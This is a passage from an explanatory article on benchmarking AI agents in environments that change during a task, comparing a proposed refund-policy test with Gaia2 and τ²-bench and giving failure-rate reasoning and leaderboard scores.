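This failure rate covers only refunds during which a change happens, and it is much higher than the rate across all refunds. Suppose the shop pays 10,000 refunds a month, and the limit changes during one in 1,000 of them. An agent that mishandles 10% of changes would pay about one wrong refund a month. Thirty clean runs may be enough when the risk is a $30 overpayment, but not for an agent that approves large insurance claims.

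The same rule applies to the first EnvOS audit. Accepting none of 26 corrupted records is still compatible with a true acceptance rate of about 11%, and even that figure assumes the 26 were a fair sample of the faults that occur in practice.

### What Gaia2 and τ²-bench leave out

Two public benchmarks also let the world change while an agent works. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) has 1,120 tasks set in a simulated phone with messages, a calendar, shopping and other apps. The phone's clock keeps running while the model generates its output. In the Adaptability tasks, the agent has to respond to changes, for example by updating the calendar when a friend suggests another time for a property viewing. In the Time tasks, it has to act by a deadline, for example by ordering a cab if nobody replies within three minutes.

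| Model | Adaptability | Time | Time, with the model's delays removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 40.4% | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38.1% | 8.1% | 26.7% |

Removing the delays works much like Chen and Wang's paused version. GPT-5 scored zero partly because it responded slowly, but it still failed about two thirds of the Time tasks when its thinking took no time. GPT-5 (high) also had the best overall score, 42.1%. It was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026, but the newest entry was from September 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the strongest current models perform.

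*τ²-Bench* (2025) tests customer service agents with a simulated user who can act as well as talk. In its telecom tasks, the agent and the user both have tools that change the same system, so the agent has to guide the user and keep track of what the user has done. The score depends on the final state of the database. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) gives the example of an order that must end up with the status "refunded". The simulated user can also introduce errors. It made mistakes in 16% of the telecom conversations and critical mistakes in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in the retail tasks of the original τ-bench.

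Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released its successor *τ³-Bench* in March 2026, adding voice conversations and large collections of company documents and repairing some of the older tasks. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which covers the banking tasks, with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Those tasks require an agent to find the right rule in a large knowledge base and carry out several steps, so an agent can score low without relying on outdated information.

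| | Gaia2 | τ²-bench | Refund test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the change | Scheduled events | The user's actions | One change to the policy |
| How the agent learns of it | Usually a notification | From the user or a tool | Only by looking again |
| What the score covers | Every action that changes something, and its timing | The final database | The committed refund and any other changes |
| Matched harmless change | No | No | Yes |

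Gaia2 makes changes easier to notice than the refund test does. By default, it adds notifications of important events to the agent's context before the next model call, and the instructions for the property viewing specify what to do if the friend suggests a new time. Gaia2 also doesn't directly penalize extra reads, so its score doesn't count needless re-checks. Its closest equivalent to a control with unrelated changes is a set of tasks with added noise, but that noise combines irrelevant events with tool failures, and the score can't separate their effects. STT-Arena's mid-task changes always break the agent's plan, so it can't detect overreaction to harmless changes either.

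A builder can still reuse parts of both benchmarks. τ²-bench's retail tasks already have simulated customers, orders and a database to score, so the refund test would mainly need a policy limit, a trigger and the three controls. The scorer would have to compute the expected result from the limit in force when the refund is paid, because scoring against an answer written before the run would mark the correct refund as wrong.
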